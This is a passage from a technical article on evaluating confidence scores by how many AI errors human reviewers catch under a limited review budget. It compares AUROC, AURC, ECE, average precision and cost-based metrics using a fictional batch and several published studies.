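This is 0.10 × 0.3175 = 0.032 for score A and 0.10 × 0.176 = 0.018 for score B. Replacing the mean with p/2 + (1 − p) × AUROC gives the formula Traub and colleagues derived for AUGRC. Their result and Gulati and Wunder's are two forms of the same identity.

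AURC averages selective risk, so it has an extra factor:

AURC = mean of p(1 − R(m)) × 1/(1 − m)

The weight 1/(1 − m) is 1.05 at a 5% budget, 2 at a 50% budget and 10 at a 90% budget. For score A, nearly half of the AURC comes from budgets of more than 500 reviews, and about 12% from budgets of up to 100. AUROC and AUGRC weight every budget equally, so budgets of up to 100 reviews get a tenth of the weight. A team that can review 50 outputs a day has little reason to use either weighting.

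| Metric | Score A | Score B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.115 | 0 | B |
| AUROC | 0.703 | 0.860 | B |
| AURC | 0.062 | 0.025 | B |
| AUGRC | 0.032 | 0.018 | B |
| Errors caught in 50 reviews | 40 | 25 | A |
| Errors caught in 100 reviews | 43 | 42 | A |
| Errors caught in 200 reviews | 50 | 75 | B |

Score B does better on all four summary metrics, but a team with a budget of 50 reviews would catch 15 fewer errors with it. B becomes the better choice at about 106 reviews, where the capture curves cross.

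The disagreement can be far larger. In the previous section's ordering, with all 100 errors just above the cutoff, AUROC was 0.944 but 50 reviews caught no errors. If a score instead gives half the errors the lowest confidence in the batch and the other half the highest, its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing, but 50 reviews catch 50 errors, the maximum possible. With an error rate of 10% and a budget of 5%, you can infer very little about capture from AUROC alone.

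### When the summary metrics must agree with capture

If one score's capture curve is never below another's and is above it somewhere, that score catches at least as many errors at every budget. It also has the higher mean capture, and therefore the higher AUROC and the lower AUGRC. Its AURC is lower too, because AURC's weights are all positive. A developer can then use any of these metrics to choose between the two scores without knowing the budget. ECE can't be used this way, because it can be high or low for any capture curve.

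When the curves cross, each score is better at some budgets, and which one has the better average depends on the weights. A higher AUROC then guarantees only that the score catches more errors at some budget, possibly one nobody will use.

If AUROC favours one score and AURC the other on the same outputs, the capture curves must cross somewhere. The curves can also cross when the metrics agree, as they do in the table, where all the summary metrics favour score B. Agreement between metrics therefore can't replace drawing the curves. Comparing two capture curves takes no more labels than calculating AUROC on the same test set, because both use the same sorted list of right and wrong outputs.

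### Metrics for the budgets a team might have

The most direct metric is error capture at the actual budget, often written as recall at k, where k is the number or percentage of outputs reviewed. Its weakness is that it covers only one budget, which matters when the budget isn't settled. For example, reporting only capture at 50 reviews wouldn't show that score B would be far better at 200.

Drawing the capture curve only over plausible budgets deals with this. A developer who needs a single number can use the average capture over that range. For budgets from 0 to 10%, mean capture is 0.31 with score A and 0.23 with score B, compared with 0.50 for a perfect ordering and 0.05 for a random one. Rescaling so that random is 0 and perfect is 1 gives 0.57 for A and 0.40 for B. The prediction-rejection ratios for that range are the same to two decimals, because the two metrics differ only in the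 weight 1/(1 − m), which is at most 1.11 at these budgets.

The upper limit needs some care because the score with the higher average can catch fewer errors at the team's actual budget. Score A catches more errors than B only at budgets below 10.6%, but it has the higher average for any limit up to about 18%. If the limit were 15% and the team turned out to have 150 reviews, A would have the higher average, but B would catch 58 errors and A only 47.

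When the budget varies in a known way, it makes more sense to weight the capture at each budget by how often that budget occurs. Suppose a team can review 50 answers on most days and 200 on others. Score A catches 15 more errors than score B on a day with 50 reviews, and score B catches 25 more than score A on a day with 200. Score A catches more errors on average as long as fewer than three days in eight have the larger budget. This weighted average is the team's expected error capture per day, which AUROC and AURC don't measure.

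Marketers call the same curve a cumulative gains chart and use it to see what share of likely buyers a mailing would reach if it went only to the top 10% or 20% of a list. A closer equivalent in software engineering is effort-aware defect prediction, which ranks pieces of code by how likely they are to contain a bug and measures how many of the bugs an inspection would find if it covered a fixed share of the code. The usual share is 20%, though *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction* (2017) says there is "nothing magical" about that number. *Improving classifier-based effort-aware software defect prediction by reducing ranking errors* (2024) describes recall at 20% effort as the most practical and interpretable of the field's metrics.

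The field also has an area metric, Popt, which is one minus the area between a model's curve and the best possible curve. *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025), a thesis on secure software engineering, finds Popt harder to interpret than the share of bugs found, because doubling Popt doesn't double the benefit to the user. Doubling capture at a given budget does double the number of errors caught.

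*Refactoring ≠ Bug-Inducing* (2025) reports recall at 20% effort and its inverse, the effort needed to reach 20% recall. The inverse helps a manager with a recall target decide how many reviewers to hire. To catch 40 of the 100 errors in the fictional batch, a team would need 50 reviews with score A and 95 with score B. To catch 75, it would need far fewer reviews with score B than with score A.

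Defect prediction also measures effort in lines of code instead of files, because long files take longer to inspect. The same applies to AI outputs of very different lengths. Suppose reviewers have 20 minutes, enough to check either one long answer with a 50% chance of being wrong or four short ones with a 20% chance each. The long answer has the lowest confidence, but the four short ones contain 0.8 errors on average, compared with 0.5 for the long one. A team with a fixed amount of review time should rank outputs by the chance of an error per minute of review, as Popt ranks code by bug probability divided by size. This ranking depends on the confidence values themselves, so recalibrating them can change the order and therefore how many errors reviewers catch.

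Drug researchers face a similar problem, which they call "early recognition", because laboratories can test only the top of a long ranked list. *Evaluating Virtual Screening Methods* (2007) reviews metrics for it. One widely used metric, BEDROC, which Truchon and Bayly proposed, has no hard cutoff and instead gives each find a weight that falls exponentially down the list. The user sets how fast the weight falls, and *Prodrug-ML* reports results for rates of 20, 50 and 80. At a rate of 20, an error at the front of the review queue has a weight of 1, one 5% of the way down has a weight of 0.37, and one 10% down has 0.14. At this rate, score A gets about 0.61 and score B about 0.50, on a scale from 0 for the worst order to 1 for the best.

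*Structure-Based Virtual Screening* describes an objection by Nicholls, who found that BEDROC and AUROC are correlated in simulations of drug screening and concluded that AUROC is enough. A correlation across many methods may justify using AUROC to identify the very poor ones, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two good methods whose curves cross.

### Average precision

Average precision also puts more weight on small budgets, and it needs no cutoff or decay rate. If reviewers work through the whole batch from the least confident output upward and record their review precision so far each time they find an error, average precision is the mean of the recorded values. It is also the usual estimate of the area under a precision-recall curve, which for this task plots review precision against error capture, as Kivlichan and colleagues explain.

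McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show exactly how it differs from AUROC. For each error, let m be the budget needed to reach it, and F the share of all correct outputs that reviewers have checked by then. Then

AUROC = 1 − average of F

average precision = 1 − (1 − p) × average of F/m

Checking correct outputs wastes reviewers' time, and F measures this waste. AUROC gives F the same weight at every budget. Average precision divides F by the budget, m, which multiplies it by 20 for an error found at a 5% budget and by only 1.1 for one found at a 90% budget. AURC weights F by 1/(1 − m), which increases with the budget.

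For the fictional batch, average precision is 0.43 with score A and 0.39 with score B. Software that treats each tied band as a single step gives 0.40 and 0.36. Like BEDROC, average precision is higher for the score that catches more errors in 50 reviews. A perfect ordering would get 1. A random ordering would get about the error rate, here 0.10, so figures from test sets with different error rates are not comparable.

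McDermott and colleagues also consider a developer who fixes a single ranking mistake by swapping a wrong output with the correct one just ahead of it in the review queue. AUROC rises by the same amount wherever the pair is. Average precision strongly tends to rise more when the pair is nearer the front. Their second theorem states that this always happens, but there are exceptions when errors come in clumps. For example, suppose ten outputs in review order are four correct, four wrong, one correct and one wrong. Swapping the fourth and fifth raises average precision by 0.010, but swapping the last two raises it by 0.011.

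Many researchers justify using average precision by saying it is better than AUROC when the cases to be found are rare, as wrong outputs usually are. In a search of more than 1.5 million papers, McDermott and colleagues found 424 that made this claim, 167 of them without a citation. They argue that the choice between the two metrics should depend on how people will use the ranking, not on how rare the cases are.

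Their advice needs adapting for a review team. They recommend AUROC when missing a case is very harmful, as in cancer screening, because the operator will then flag many people and the order at the top hardly matters. Missed errors may also be very harmful for a team that can review only 50 outputs, but the team can't respond by reviewing more. Its situation is more like their example for average precision, in which a laboratory can test only the most promising molecules.

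Average precision still doesn't depend on the actual budget. The order that puts all the errors just above the cutoff has an average precision of 0.45, slightly higher than score A's, but 50 reviews catch no errors with that order and 40 with score A. With 200 reviews, score B catches 25 more errors than score A, even though score A has the higher average precision.

Average precision can also favour some groups of outputs over others. McDermott and colleagues simulated a ranking of two groups, where the cases to be found made up 5% of one group and 1% of the other. They repeatedly made small random changes to the order and kept the version with the best average precision. The ranking improved within the 5% group and got worse within the 1% group. When they selected by AUROC instead, it improved within both. If an assistant makes many mistakes in travel answers and few in medical ones, choosing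 a score by average precision could likewise improve the order of the travel answers at the expense of the medical ones.

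## Which metrics have predicted error capture in experiments?

The fictional batch was designed to make the metrics disagree about scores A and B. Capture curves of real confidence scores might seldom cross this way. If so, a team could choose a score by AUROC or ECE and still catch nearly as many errors. Testing this requires both a summary metric and the number of errors caught at a fixed budget, for several scores on the same outputs, and few researchers report both.

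### AUROC and average precision

Gulati and Wunder come closest to answering this question. Three open language models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) solved grade-school word problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH. Each model then judged whether its own answer was correct. One confidence score, the judge, is the probability the model gave to "yes" rather than "no". The other, the probe, comes from small neural networks that take the model's internal activity as input as it judges its answer. These networks were trained on several thousand answers already marked right or wrong, while the judge needed no such labels.

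For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, AUROC does not favor the probe, which scores 0.858 to the judge's 0.873, a difference within sampling error. But when people review 5% of the answers (66 answers), the probe catches 43 of the 107 errors (40.2%) and the judge catches 33 (30.8%). Ten errors is a small difference, and the paper's confidence interval for the gain in capture runs from about 2 to 18 percentage points. The judge must catch more errors than the probe at some larger budgets on this test set, because its AUROC is higher and mean capture over all budgets follows from AUROC.

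The probe caught more errors than the judge when 5% of outputs were reviewed, in all six combinations of model and test. The differences below are probe minus judge, and the last column shows the gain in capture converted into review precision.

| Model and test | Error rate | AUROC difference | Average precision difference | Error capture, judge | Error capture, probe | Gain in review precision |
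|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, GSM8K | 6.1% | +0.030 | +0.203 | 26.3% | 48.7% | 27 points |
| Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 8.1% | −0.015 | +0.120 | 30.8% | 40.2% | 15 points |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 17.8% | +0.116 | +0.233 | 12.0% | 22.7% | 38 points |
| Gemma 3, MATH | 18.4% | +0.092 | +0.237 | 20.0% | 25.4% | 20 points |
| Qwen2.5, MATH | 27.0% | +0.040 | +0.081 | 15.7% | 17.0% | 7 points |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 49.4% | +0.169 | +0.194 | 8.0% | 10.1% | 21 points |

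Average precision, with errors as the cases to be found, was higher for the probe in all six comparisons, and AUROC was higher for it in five. Both metrics were therefore usually higher for the score that was better for reviewers, and the one exception for AUROC was a near tie.

AUROC and average precision were less good at predicting how much reviewers would gain. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Its value for the gains in review precision is 0.43 with the AUROC differences and 0.66 with those in average precision. The paper doesn't report these correlations, which were calculated from its tables. Six points are far too few to support a conclusion, since an unrelated metric would reach 0.66 or more by chance about one time in eleven.

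In the last row, Llama 3.1 on MATH, the probe was already at the capture ceiling, so no score could have improved on it. AUROC still looks worse without that row, with correlations of 0.50 and 0.70.

The choice of outcome matters more. When the outcome is the gain in capture instead of review precision, the correlation drops to −0.31 for AUROC and 0.49 for average precision. Gains in capture partly reflect the error rate, because ten extra errors are a larger share of the total when errors are rare. The share of errors caught is no easier to compare across tests than the gain. The probe had its highest AUROC, 0.914, for Gemma 3 on MATH, but it caught about half as large a share of the errors there as it did for the same model on GSM8K.

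The probe's advantage also shrank at larger review budgets in some settings. At a 10% budget, the probe was still ahead in all six settings, but clearly ahead in only four. At 20%, it was no longer clear which of the two scores was better for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 on GSM8K.

How the judge's score is recorded also mattered. About 96% of Qwen2.5's probabilities on GSM8K were within 0.02 of 0 or 1, but most of the ranking information is in the tiny differences among them. Replacing the probability with a yes-or-no verdict lowers AUROC from 0.873 to 0.582. A team that stores confidence to two decimal places could lose much of that information without noticing.

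The study covers only mathematics, with fairly small models and one set of generated answers. The answer checker for MATH treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different, so some answers counted as errors are correct. Gulati and Wunder report no calibration metric because the probe's outputs aren't meant to be probabilities, so the study can't test whether ECE predicts error capture.

### A case where AUROC picks the wrong review order

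*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger dataset of comparisons in which a person rated two AI systems against each other on four criteria and also named an overall winner. A simple rule picks the system that won more criteria. The rule gave a verdict in 26,710 comparisons, and in 487 of them the person had named the other system as the overall winner. The paper treats these 487 as errors and measures how many of them different review orders would catch at seven budgets from 1% to 20%.

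Three of the orders use nothing but the four ratings:

- Smallest margin starts with the verdicts where the winner led by one criterion, then by two, and so on.
- Any conflict starts with the verdicts where the losing system won at least one criterion.
- Two-to-one split starts with the verdicts where the winner took two criteria, the loser took one and the fourth was tied.

Reviewers choose at random among verdicts with the same priority. The summary metrics for each review order are calculated from the paper's counts and shown here beside the capture rates it reports.

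| Review order | AUROC | AURC | Average precision | Capture at 5% | Capture at 10% | Capture at 15% | Capture at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin | 0.83 | 0.0039 | 0.06 | 16.0% | 32.1% | 48.1% | 64.1% |
| Any conflict | 0.75 | 0.0088 | 0.07 | 26.8% | 53.6% | 61.5% | 63.8% |
| Two-to-one split | 0.73 | 0.0095 | 0.08 | 32.4% | 54.8% | 57.4% | 59.9% |

AUROC and AURC both rank the smallest margin first and the two-to-one split last, but at a 5% budget the reverse order is correct. With 1,335 reviews, people would catch 158 errors by starting with the two-to-one splits and 78 by starting with the smallest margins. Average precision gives the correct order at 5% and 10%, while AUROC and AURC give it at 20%. The smallest margin catches more errors than the two-to-one split only once the budget exceeds about 18%, or nearly 5,000 verdicts.

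The margin does badly at small budgets because it gives two kinds of verdict the same score. The winner leads by one criterion both when it wins two criteria to one and when it wins one and ties on the other three. Of the 2,222 verdicts of the first kind, 11.8% were errors, compared with 3.0% of the 4,619 verdicts of the second kind. The margin's AUROC is high because none of the 11,372 verdicts with a lead of three or four criteria was an error, but that doesn't help anyone choose which 1,335 verdicts to review first.

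Pan and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to 18,674 earlier verdicts to predict which ones would be errors. At a 5% budget, it caught 42.9% of the errors, more than any of the three simple orders. At 8.3%, it caught 53.8%, about the same as the two-to-one split's 54.0%. Which order catches more errors also depends on how an error is defined. If a verdict also counts as wrong when the person called the comparison a tie, there are 2,035 errors, and the smallest-margin order catches 27.9% of them at a 10% budget, compared with 25.1% for the two-to-one split.

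This example is probably more extreme than most. Two of the orders have only two priority levels, which bends their capture curves sharply, while most confidence scores have many levels. The verdicts also come from a rule applied to human ratings rather than from an AI system, and an error is a verdict that disagrees with a person's stated preference.

### An older test on toxic comments

The link between average precision and small review budgets has some earlier support. In 2021, Kivlichan and colleagues trained versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. They compared five ways of getting uncertainty from it: a single network, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of ten networks, SNGP (which modifies the network to behave like a statistical model called a Gaussian process) and an ensemble of SNGP networks. A simulated moderator then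 corrected between 0.1% and 20% of the comments. These are the results on Wikipedia comments with the standard training loss:

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP ensemble | 0.0281 | 0.0549 | 0.9249 | 0.4158 |
| SNGP | 0.0280 | 0.0548 | 0.9238 | 0.4063 |
| Single network | 0.0245 | 0.0548 | 0.9230 | 0.4053 |
| Ensemble | 0.0235 | 0.0544 | 0.9245 | 0.4045 |
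| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.0198 | 0.0508 | 0.9282 | 0.4020 |

According to the paper, the methods trained with this loss ranked in the same order by average precision as by review precision at small budgets. Monte Carlo dropout had the highest AUROC of the five methods but the lowest average precision.

When Kivlichan and colleagues also trained every method with focal loss, which gives more weight to difficult comments, the SNGP ensemble had the highest review precision, but two other methods had higher average precision. The methods differ by at most 0.014 in average precision in the table, and the paper shows review precision only as curves on a graph. This is weak evidence for average precision, though it agrees with the two newer studies.

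### Calibration error and the Brier score

In the table of toxic-comment results, ranking the five methods by ECE exactly reverses their order by average precision, so the best-calibrated method has the lowest average precision. Ranking by Brier score gives almost the same reversed order. Kivlichan and colleagues conclude that the Brier score is a poor guide to how well a model and a moderator work together.

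These results don't show that poor calibration helps reviewers. The paper also tested the models on comments from news sites, where ranking the methods by ECE agreed somewhat with ranking them by average precision (rank correlation 0.4). For the Brier score, the correlation was zero. The five methods were so close together that all of these figures could easily change in another run.

The paper's own metric for joint performance shows the same inconsistency. It measures how well the final toxicity scores separate toxic comments from harmless ones after the moderator has made corrections. Among the ten models tested (five methods, each with two training losses), the one with the best joint performance on Wikipedia comments had the lowest ECE (0.0075) and the lowest Brier score. On news comments, the best model had the highest ECE (0.1998) and the highest Brier score, so choosing a model by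 either ECE or Brier score would have ruled it out.

ECE isn't a dependable substitute for AUROC either. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, measured both for 523 classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Across all the classifiers, the rank correlation between ECE and AUROC was −0.44, so those with higher AUROC tended to have lower ECE. But the correlation differed between families of similar networks. It was −0.74 among 33 ResNets and +0.76 among 28 XCiTs, so a developer who chose an XCiT for its low ECE would tend to get one that was worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

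The same study found that temperature scaling improved AUROC consistently and by a large amount, whereas Rabanser and Papernot found almost no effect. With 1,000 classes, the order of outputs has a lot of room to change. Underconfident classifiers, which got a fitted temperature below 1, tended to gain AUROC, while those with a temperature above 1 tended to lose it. Even then, AUROC and ECE didn't reliably improve together, and temperature scaling sometimes made ECE worse because it minimizes a different loss.

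Galil and colleagues' results show that ECE can mislead someone who wants a good ranking. They didn't simulate a review budget, so their results don't show how many errors a team would miss by relying on ECE.

### When the models differ in accuracy

Most of the comparisons so far have been between scores for the same outputs, or for models with nearly the same accuracy. A team choosing between whole systems also has to consider how often each one is wrong, and reviewers make mistakes too. *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* (Konuk, Welch and colleagues, 2024) includes both kinds of error. It used ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients whose diagnoses were known from tissue samples. Sixty-six doctors had read the images, about 14 for each patient, so the researchers could use actual readings for the cases that the software referred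 to a doctor.

One study compared seven ways of training a network and estimating its certainty. It measured the F1 score of the software and doctors together, averaged over referral rates from zero to 50%. The F1 score combines the share of positive cases found with the share of positive diagnoses that were correct. Unlike error capture, this average also depends on the doctors' errors and the software's own accuracy.

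Konuk and colleagues conclude that the usual metrics can be misleading. For example, temperature scaling had unremarkable ECE and AURC but gave the best joint result when each system used its ideal referral rate. The full results in the paper's supplement, *Assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, are more mixed than this conclusion suggests. The table gives rank correlations calculated from those results. A positive number means that methods that scored better on the metric also tended to have a better joint result.

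| Test data | Joint F1, lowest to highest | ECE | AURC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospitals and devices | 0.776–0.788 | −0.07 | −0.06 | −0.83 |
| New hospitals | 0.728–0.760 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| New ultrasound devices | 0.776–0.784 | −0.71 | 0.05 | −0.33 |

At new hospitals, AURC ranked the seven methods in almost the same order as the joint result, and ECE did nearly as well. This was the only test where the methods differed by more than about one point of F1. The low and negative correlations in the other two tests may be mostly noise, because the methods hardly differed and the test on familiar hospitals had only 278 patients. The study does show that a sizeable difference in ECE or AURC may have no practical consequence. On familiar hospitals, the ensemble's ECE was less than half that of test-time augmentation (0.027 against 0.065), but its joint result was very slightly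 worse.

AUROC did worse than AURC in all three tests, most likely because it ignores how accurate the software is. On data from familiar hospitals, the method with the highest AUROC had the lowest F1, both on its own and jointly with doctors. Its confidence scores were better at separating errors from correct outputs, but it made more errors. When doctors review at most 10% of cases, the joint F1 depends mainly on the software's own F1, and the methods rank in largely the same order on both.

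The ideal referral rate also differed widely between methods. On cases from familiar hospitals, one method worked best when doctors read 40% of the cases, and temperature scaling worked best when they read 5%. A hospital whose doctors could read only 5% of cases could not achieve the first method's best result.

Galil and colleagues take the opposite view of AUROC because they have a different task in mind. They imagine one stock-market model that is right 95% of the time but always reports the same confidence, and another that is right only 40% of the time but is always less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. The second has a perfect AUROC, and an investor can ignore its low-confidence predictions. The first model scores better on ECE and AURC, which Galil and colleagues count against those metrics.

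A review team can't ignore the doubtful outputs, because everything it doesn't check goes out. If people review 5% of the predictions, accuracy rises to 95.25% with the first model and to 45% with the second. The first model also has better ECE and AURC, so choosing by either metric would be correct here. The paper's real example is similar. EfficientNet-V2-XL, whose selective risk never falls below 5%, has better accuracy and AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, a vision transformer whose risk falls below 5% when it answers fewer than half of the images. That lower risk would matter to a team that could review more than half of its outputs, but very few teams can.

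Differences in accuracy can also distort average precision. In the toxic-comment study, focal loss lowered average precision from about 0.41 to 0.39 on Wikipedia comments, which Kivlichan and colleagues describe as a decline in the quality of the uncertainty estimates. But focal loss also cut the error rate from 7.6% to 5.3%, and average precision tends to fall when there are fewer errors to find. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the error rate in this way, rose from about 0.925 to 0.941. Joint performance was generally better with focal loss, so choosing between the two sets of models by average precision would have favored the worse ones.

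### What to rank by

In the toxic-comment study, ranking Wikipedia comments for review by uncertainty instead of toxicity improved joint performance more than any change of model did, at every budget tested. Kivlichan and colleagues reported that the switch raised review precision by more than 30 percentage points.

Review by uncertainty caught more errors than review by toxicity only up to a budget of about 15% on Wikipedia comments and about 2% on news comments. Beyond that, review by toxicity caught more. The models wrongly flagged harmless comments more often than they missed toxic ones, so a team that works down from the comments scored most toxic eventually finds many errors. Joint performance was still better with uncertainty at these larger budgets. A moderation team with a 5% budget for news comments would therefore correct more decisions if it reviewed by toxicity, but would get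 a better final ranking of comments by toxicity if it reviewed by uncertainty.

Similarly, in Pan and colleagues' study, the model fitted to past errors caught far more errors at a 5% review budget than the margin did, using the same four ratings. The probe in Gulati and Wunder's study also learned from answers marked right or wrong. Both studies used known errors to improve the review order, which is a better use for them than choosing between metrics.

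### How little direct evidence there is

No metric in these studies picked the best option every time. Average precision has the best record for choosing between scores on the same outputs when the review budget is small, but that record consists of six pairs of scores, three review orders and five very similar toxicity models. AURC did well in the one ultrasound test where the systems clearly differed. ECE was neither consistently right nor consistently wrong.

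Teams have to choose a score by its metric on one checked sample and then use it on other outputs. None of the studies tested how many errors a score chosen this way catches in a second sample. The correlations above use the same outputs for the metric and the outcome, so a lucky sample can improve both and make the metrics look more predictive than they are. A proper test would also need more scores. It would take about 20 independent scores to distinguish a true rank correlation of 0.6 from zero with reasonable reliability.

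Such a test might not need new labels. Gulati and Wunder have published the predictions behind their results, so other researchers could split each test set in two, add more confidence scores and compare every metric with the errors caught in the second half.

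## How should serious errors, and errors that review does not fix, be counted?

Error capture counts every wrong output equally, regardless of the harm it would do, and the calculations so far have assumed that reviewers fix every error they see. Dropping either assumption can change which score is better. Suppose that 10 of the 100 wrong answers in the fictional batch are serious errors, meaning that they would cause harm above a threshold the organisation set in advance. Score A places 2 of them in band 1, and score B places 5.

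| With 50 reviews | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 40 | 25 |
| Serious errors caught | 2 | 5 |
| Error capture | 40% | 25% |
| Serious-error capture | 20% | 50% |
| Severity-weighted capture | 31% | 37% |

Serious-error capture is the share of all serious errors that are in the reviewed set. The capture ceiling limited error capture to 50% here, but it doesn't limit serious-error capture, because 50 reviews could cover all 10 serious errors.

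Severity-weighted capture gives each wrong output a harm value and measures how much of the total harm falls inside the reviewed set:

severity-weighted capture = harm of the wrong outputs reviewed / harm of all wrong outputs

The table gives a serious error a harm of 10 and any other error a harm of 1, so the batch contains 10 × 10 + 90 × 1 = 190 units of harm. Score A's reviewed set contains 58 of these units, and score B's contains 70.

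Both metrics need a test set in which someone has judged how harmful each wrong output is. Severity-weighted capture also needs a scale of harm. Here, score A is ahead if a serious error is less than 6 times as harmful as an ordinary one, and score B is ahead if it is more. The organisation should therefore fix the scale before anyone sees the results, so that nobody can choose it to favour one score. Serious-error capture needs only a decision about which errors count as serious, but it ignores the other 90 errors.

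### Ranking by expected loss

A team that cares about harm can also choose which outputs to review by the expected loss from releasing them, which is the chance that an output is wrong multiplied by the harm if it is. This requires more information than the two metrics do, because the team needs a harm value for every output before anyone knows which ones are wrong. In practice, the team has to base this value on something it can see in advance, such as the topic or the amount of money involved.

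Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022), in *A new perspective on classification*, study the same problem in businesses such as banks, whose fraud investigators can check only a few transactions a day. They prove that ranking cases from highest to lowest expected payoff is best, even if nobody knows how many the investigators will review. Later cases are never more likely to be reached than earlier ones, so moving a more valuable case behind a less valuable one cannot raise the expected total. If the expected payoffs are right, the same order is best however many cases are reviewed, although that number affects which of two imperfect scores is better.

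They trained four models on 14 datasets about fraud, credit, marketing and customers who leave, with a random daily capacity whose median was 100 cases. The model trained to put successful cases first had the highest precision among the cases investigated (0.656) and a relative profit of 0.247. The model trained on payoffs had a lower precision, 0.609, but its relative profit was 45% higher, at 0.359.

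The same experiments are weak evidence against the value of average precision to reviewers. Vanderschueren and colleagues conclude that it is a poor indicator because an ordinary classifier had the highest average precision of the four models, 0.942, but the lowest precision under limited capacity, 0.496. But an average precision of 0.942 is hard to reconcile with a queue in which only about half of the investigated cases were failures. The paper may have calculated average precision for the more common class instead of the cases to be found.

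Calibration matters again once harm enters the ranking. A strictly increasing recalibration leaves a ranking by confidence alone unchanged, but it can reverse a ranking by expected loss:

| Output | Chance of error | Harm | Expected loss | Chance squared | Expected loss with squared chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Output 1 should come first, but squaring the values puts output 2 first. The ranking depends on the ratios between the chances of error. An error in output 1 is five times as harmful, so output 1 should come first as long as its chance of error is more than a fifth of output 2's. A score that doubled every chance of error would be badly calibrated but would still put the outputs in the right order.

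A score can be well calibrated over the whole batch and still leave serious errors unreviewed, as score B's 20 answers about medication doses show. Suppose that the 5 wrong ones are the serious errors that score B leaves out of band 1, and that every wrong dose answer has a harm of 10. At a confidence of 0.99, each dose answer has a stated expected loss of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. Every answer in bands 1 and 2 ranks higher, because even one with a harm of 1 has an expected loss of at least 0.33, so none of the dose answers are among the 50 reviewed.

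If the developer recalibrates the dose answers separately, their estimated chance of error becomes 0.25 and their expected loss 2.5. If nothing distinguishes the serious errors in band 1 from the others, an answer there has an average expected loss of 1.4. Reviewers then check the 20 dose answers first and use the other 30 reviews on band 1. On average they catch 20 errors instead of 25, but 8 of these are serious instead of 5, and severity-weighted capture rises from 37% to 48%. Ranking by expected loss requires calibration within each level of harm, which an ECE for the whole batch can't confirm.

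When some reviews take longer than others, the natural rule is to divide expected loss by review time. This usually works well but isn't always optimal. Suppose reviewers have 10 minutes and three outputs to choose from:

| Output | Review time | Expected loss | Expected loss per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 minutes | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 5 minutes | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 5 minutes | 5.0 | 1.0 |

The rule picks output 1, and the remaining 4 minutes are too few for another review. Checking outputs 2 and 3 would have covered an expected loss of 10 instead of 6.6. Finding the best combination is called a knapsack problem, after the task of packing the most valuable set of items into a limited space. The simple rule never falls short of the best combination by more than the expected loss of the first output that doesn't fit, so a team that does hundreds of short reviews a day can safely use it.

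### Evaluating by cost

Another approach puts the cost of reviews and the harm of released errors on one scale and looks for the lowest total. At a fixed budget with equal harms, this adds nothing. If each of K reviews costs 1 and each released error costs h, the total is

total cost = K + h × (all errors − errors caught)

The number of errors caught is the only quantity on the right that differs between scores, so the score that catches the most errors gives the lowest cost. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) prove the equivalent result that net benefit, precision and recall all rank models in the same order when the budget and the costs are fixed.

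Cost becomes informative when the team can choose how many outputs to review. Medical researchers often use net benefit for decisions of this kind. In terms of review, and leaving out the usual division by the number of outputs, it is

net benefit = errors caught − correct outputs reviewed × t / (1 − t)

Here t is the lowest chance of error at which a review is worthwhile. With released errors costing eight times as much as reviews, t is one in eight and each unnecessary review cancels a seventh of a caught error. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, point out that a hospital may not have the capacity to act on every case above the threshold. They call the net benefit that remains under such a limit the realized net benefit. The fictional batch shows how much the limit can matter:

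| | Reviews | Errors caught | Correct answers reviewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A, no limit | 500 | 70 | 430 | 8.6 |
| Score B, no limit | 200 | 75 | 125 | 57.1 |
| Score A, at most 50 reviews | 50 | 40 | 10 | 38.6 |
| Score B, at most 50 reviews | 50 | 25 | 25 | 21.4 |

Score B has a much higher net benefit than score A when the number of reviews is unlimited, but score A has the higher net benefit when reviewers can check only 50 answers. The limit also raises score A's own net benefit, because without it reviewers would check hundreds of answers that look suspicious only because score A's confidence values are inaccurate. If the values were accurate, a limit could not raise net benefit.

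Limiting the number of cases reviewed makes little difference if the limit is close to the ideal number. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* compares two models that predict ten-year risk and select people for treatment. With a 20% risk threshold, the better model selected 58.3 people per 1,000 screened and the other selected 51.6. The better model's advantage stayed at about 1.5 event-free life years per 1,000 people when it was restricted to selecting 51.6. The people it dropped were just above the threshold, where the benefit of treatment was about equal to its cost. A team that can do only 50 reviews when it should do 200 is much further from its ideal number than the restricted model was.

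Singh and colleagues also consider a softer limit, in which a hospital with no free intensive-care beds converts surgical beds for patients at very high risk. This recovers part of the lost benefit, but each unnecessary admission costs more. Similarly, a review team could pay for overtime only to review outputs with an especially high expected loss.

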